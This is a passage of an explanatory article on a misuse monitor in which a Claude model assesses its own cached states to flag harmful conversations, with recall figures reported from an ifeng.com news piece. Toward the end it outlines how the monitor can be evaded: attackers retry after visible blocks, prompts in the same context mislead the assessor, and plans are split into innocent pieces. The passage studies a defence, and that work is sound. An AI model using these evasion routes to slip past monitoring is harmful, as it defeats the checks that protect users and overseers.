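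This takes little extra computation because the KV cache stores the vectors that attention has already computed from the activations at every layer and position, so the model doesn't have to process the conversation again. It processes the new instruction, reads the cache and writes a few tokens. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, this adds less than 2% to the computation.

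Self-assessment can be seen as a very powerful probe that applies the model itself to its stored states. It can compute distinctions that the original run never did, and it isn't limited to linear boundaries. The model's capability may matter more than the original states. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors, which had a similar design, did almost as well with states from a replay of the same transcript.

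On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

凤凰网 reports a separate test of four models in which recall at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When the developers removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, recall on those harms hardly fell. According to the report, this means Claude understands malice in general. A more modest explanation is that the model had already learned a lot about fraud and only needed training to report it. Either way, detecting harms that were left out of the training data is an advantage over a probe that detects only its labelled categories.

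When self-assessment was used to block conversations live, it only reduced the success rate of attacks from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where a flag gives the attacker no feedback, which makes evasion harder to practise but not impossible. The assessment also happens in the same context as the attack, so a prompt that leads the model to treat a request as legitimate could also lead the assessor to do so. Zhang and colleagues present the method as one layer of defence among several.

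Every night, the system groups the flags by customer, which helps distinguish false alarms from real misuse and detect harmful plans split across conversations. If an account has 100 harmless conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten or more flags is about one in 13 million. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags at 78% recall. ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the system traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer.

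False alarms within an account are rarely independent, though. A security company often asks about malware, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of its questions will probably wrongly flag many. Grouping flags by account also doesn't help if someone divides a plan into pieces so innocent that none raises a flag.
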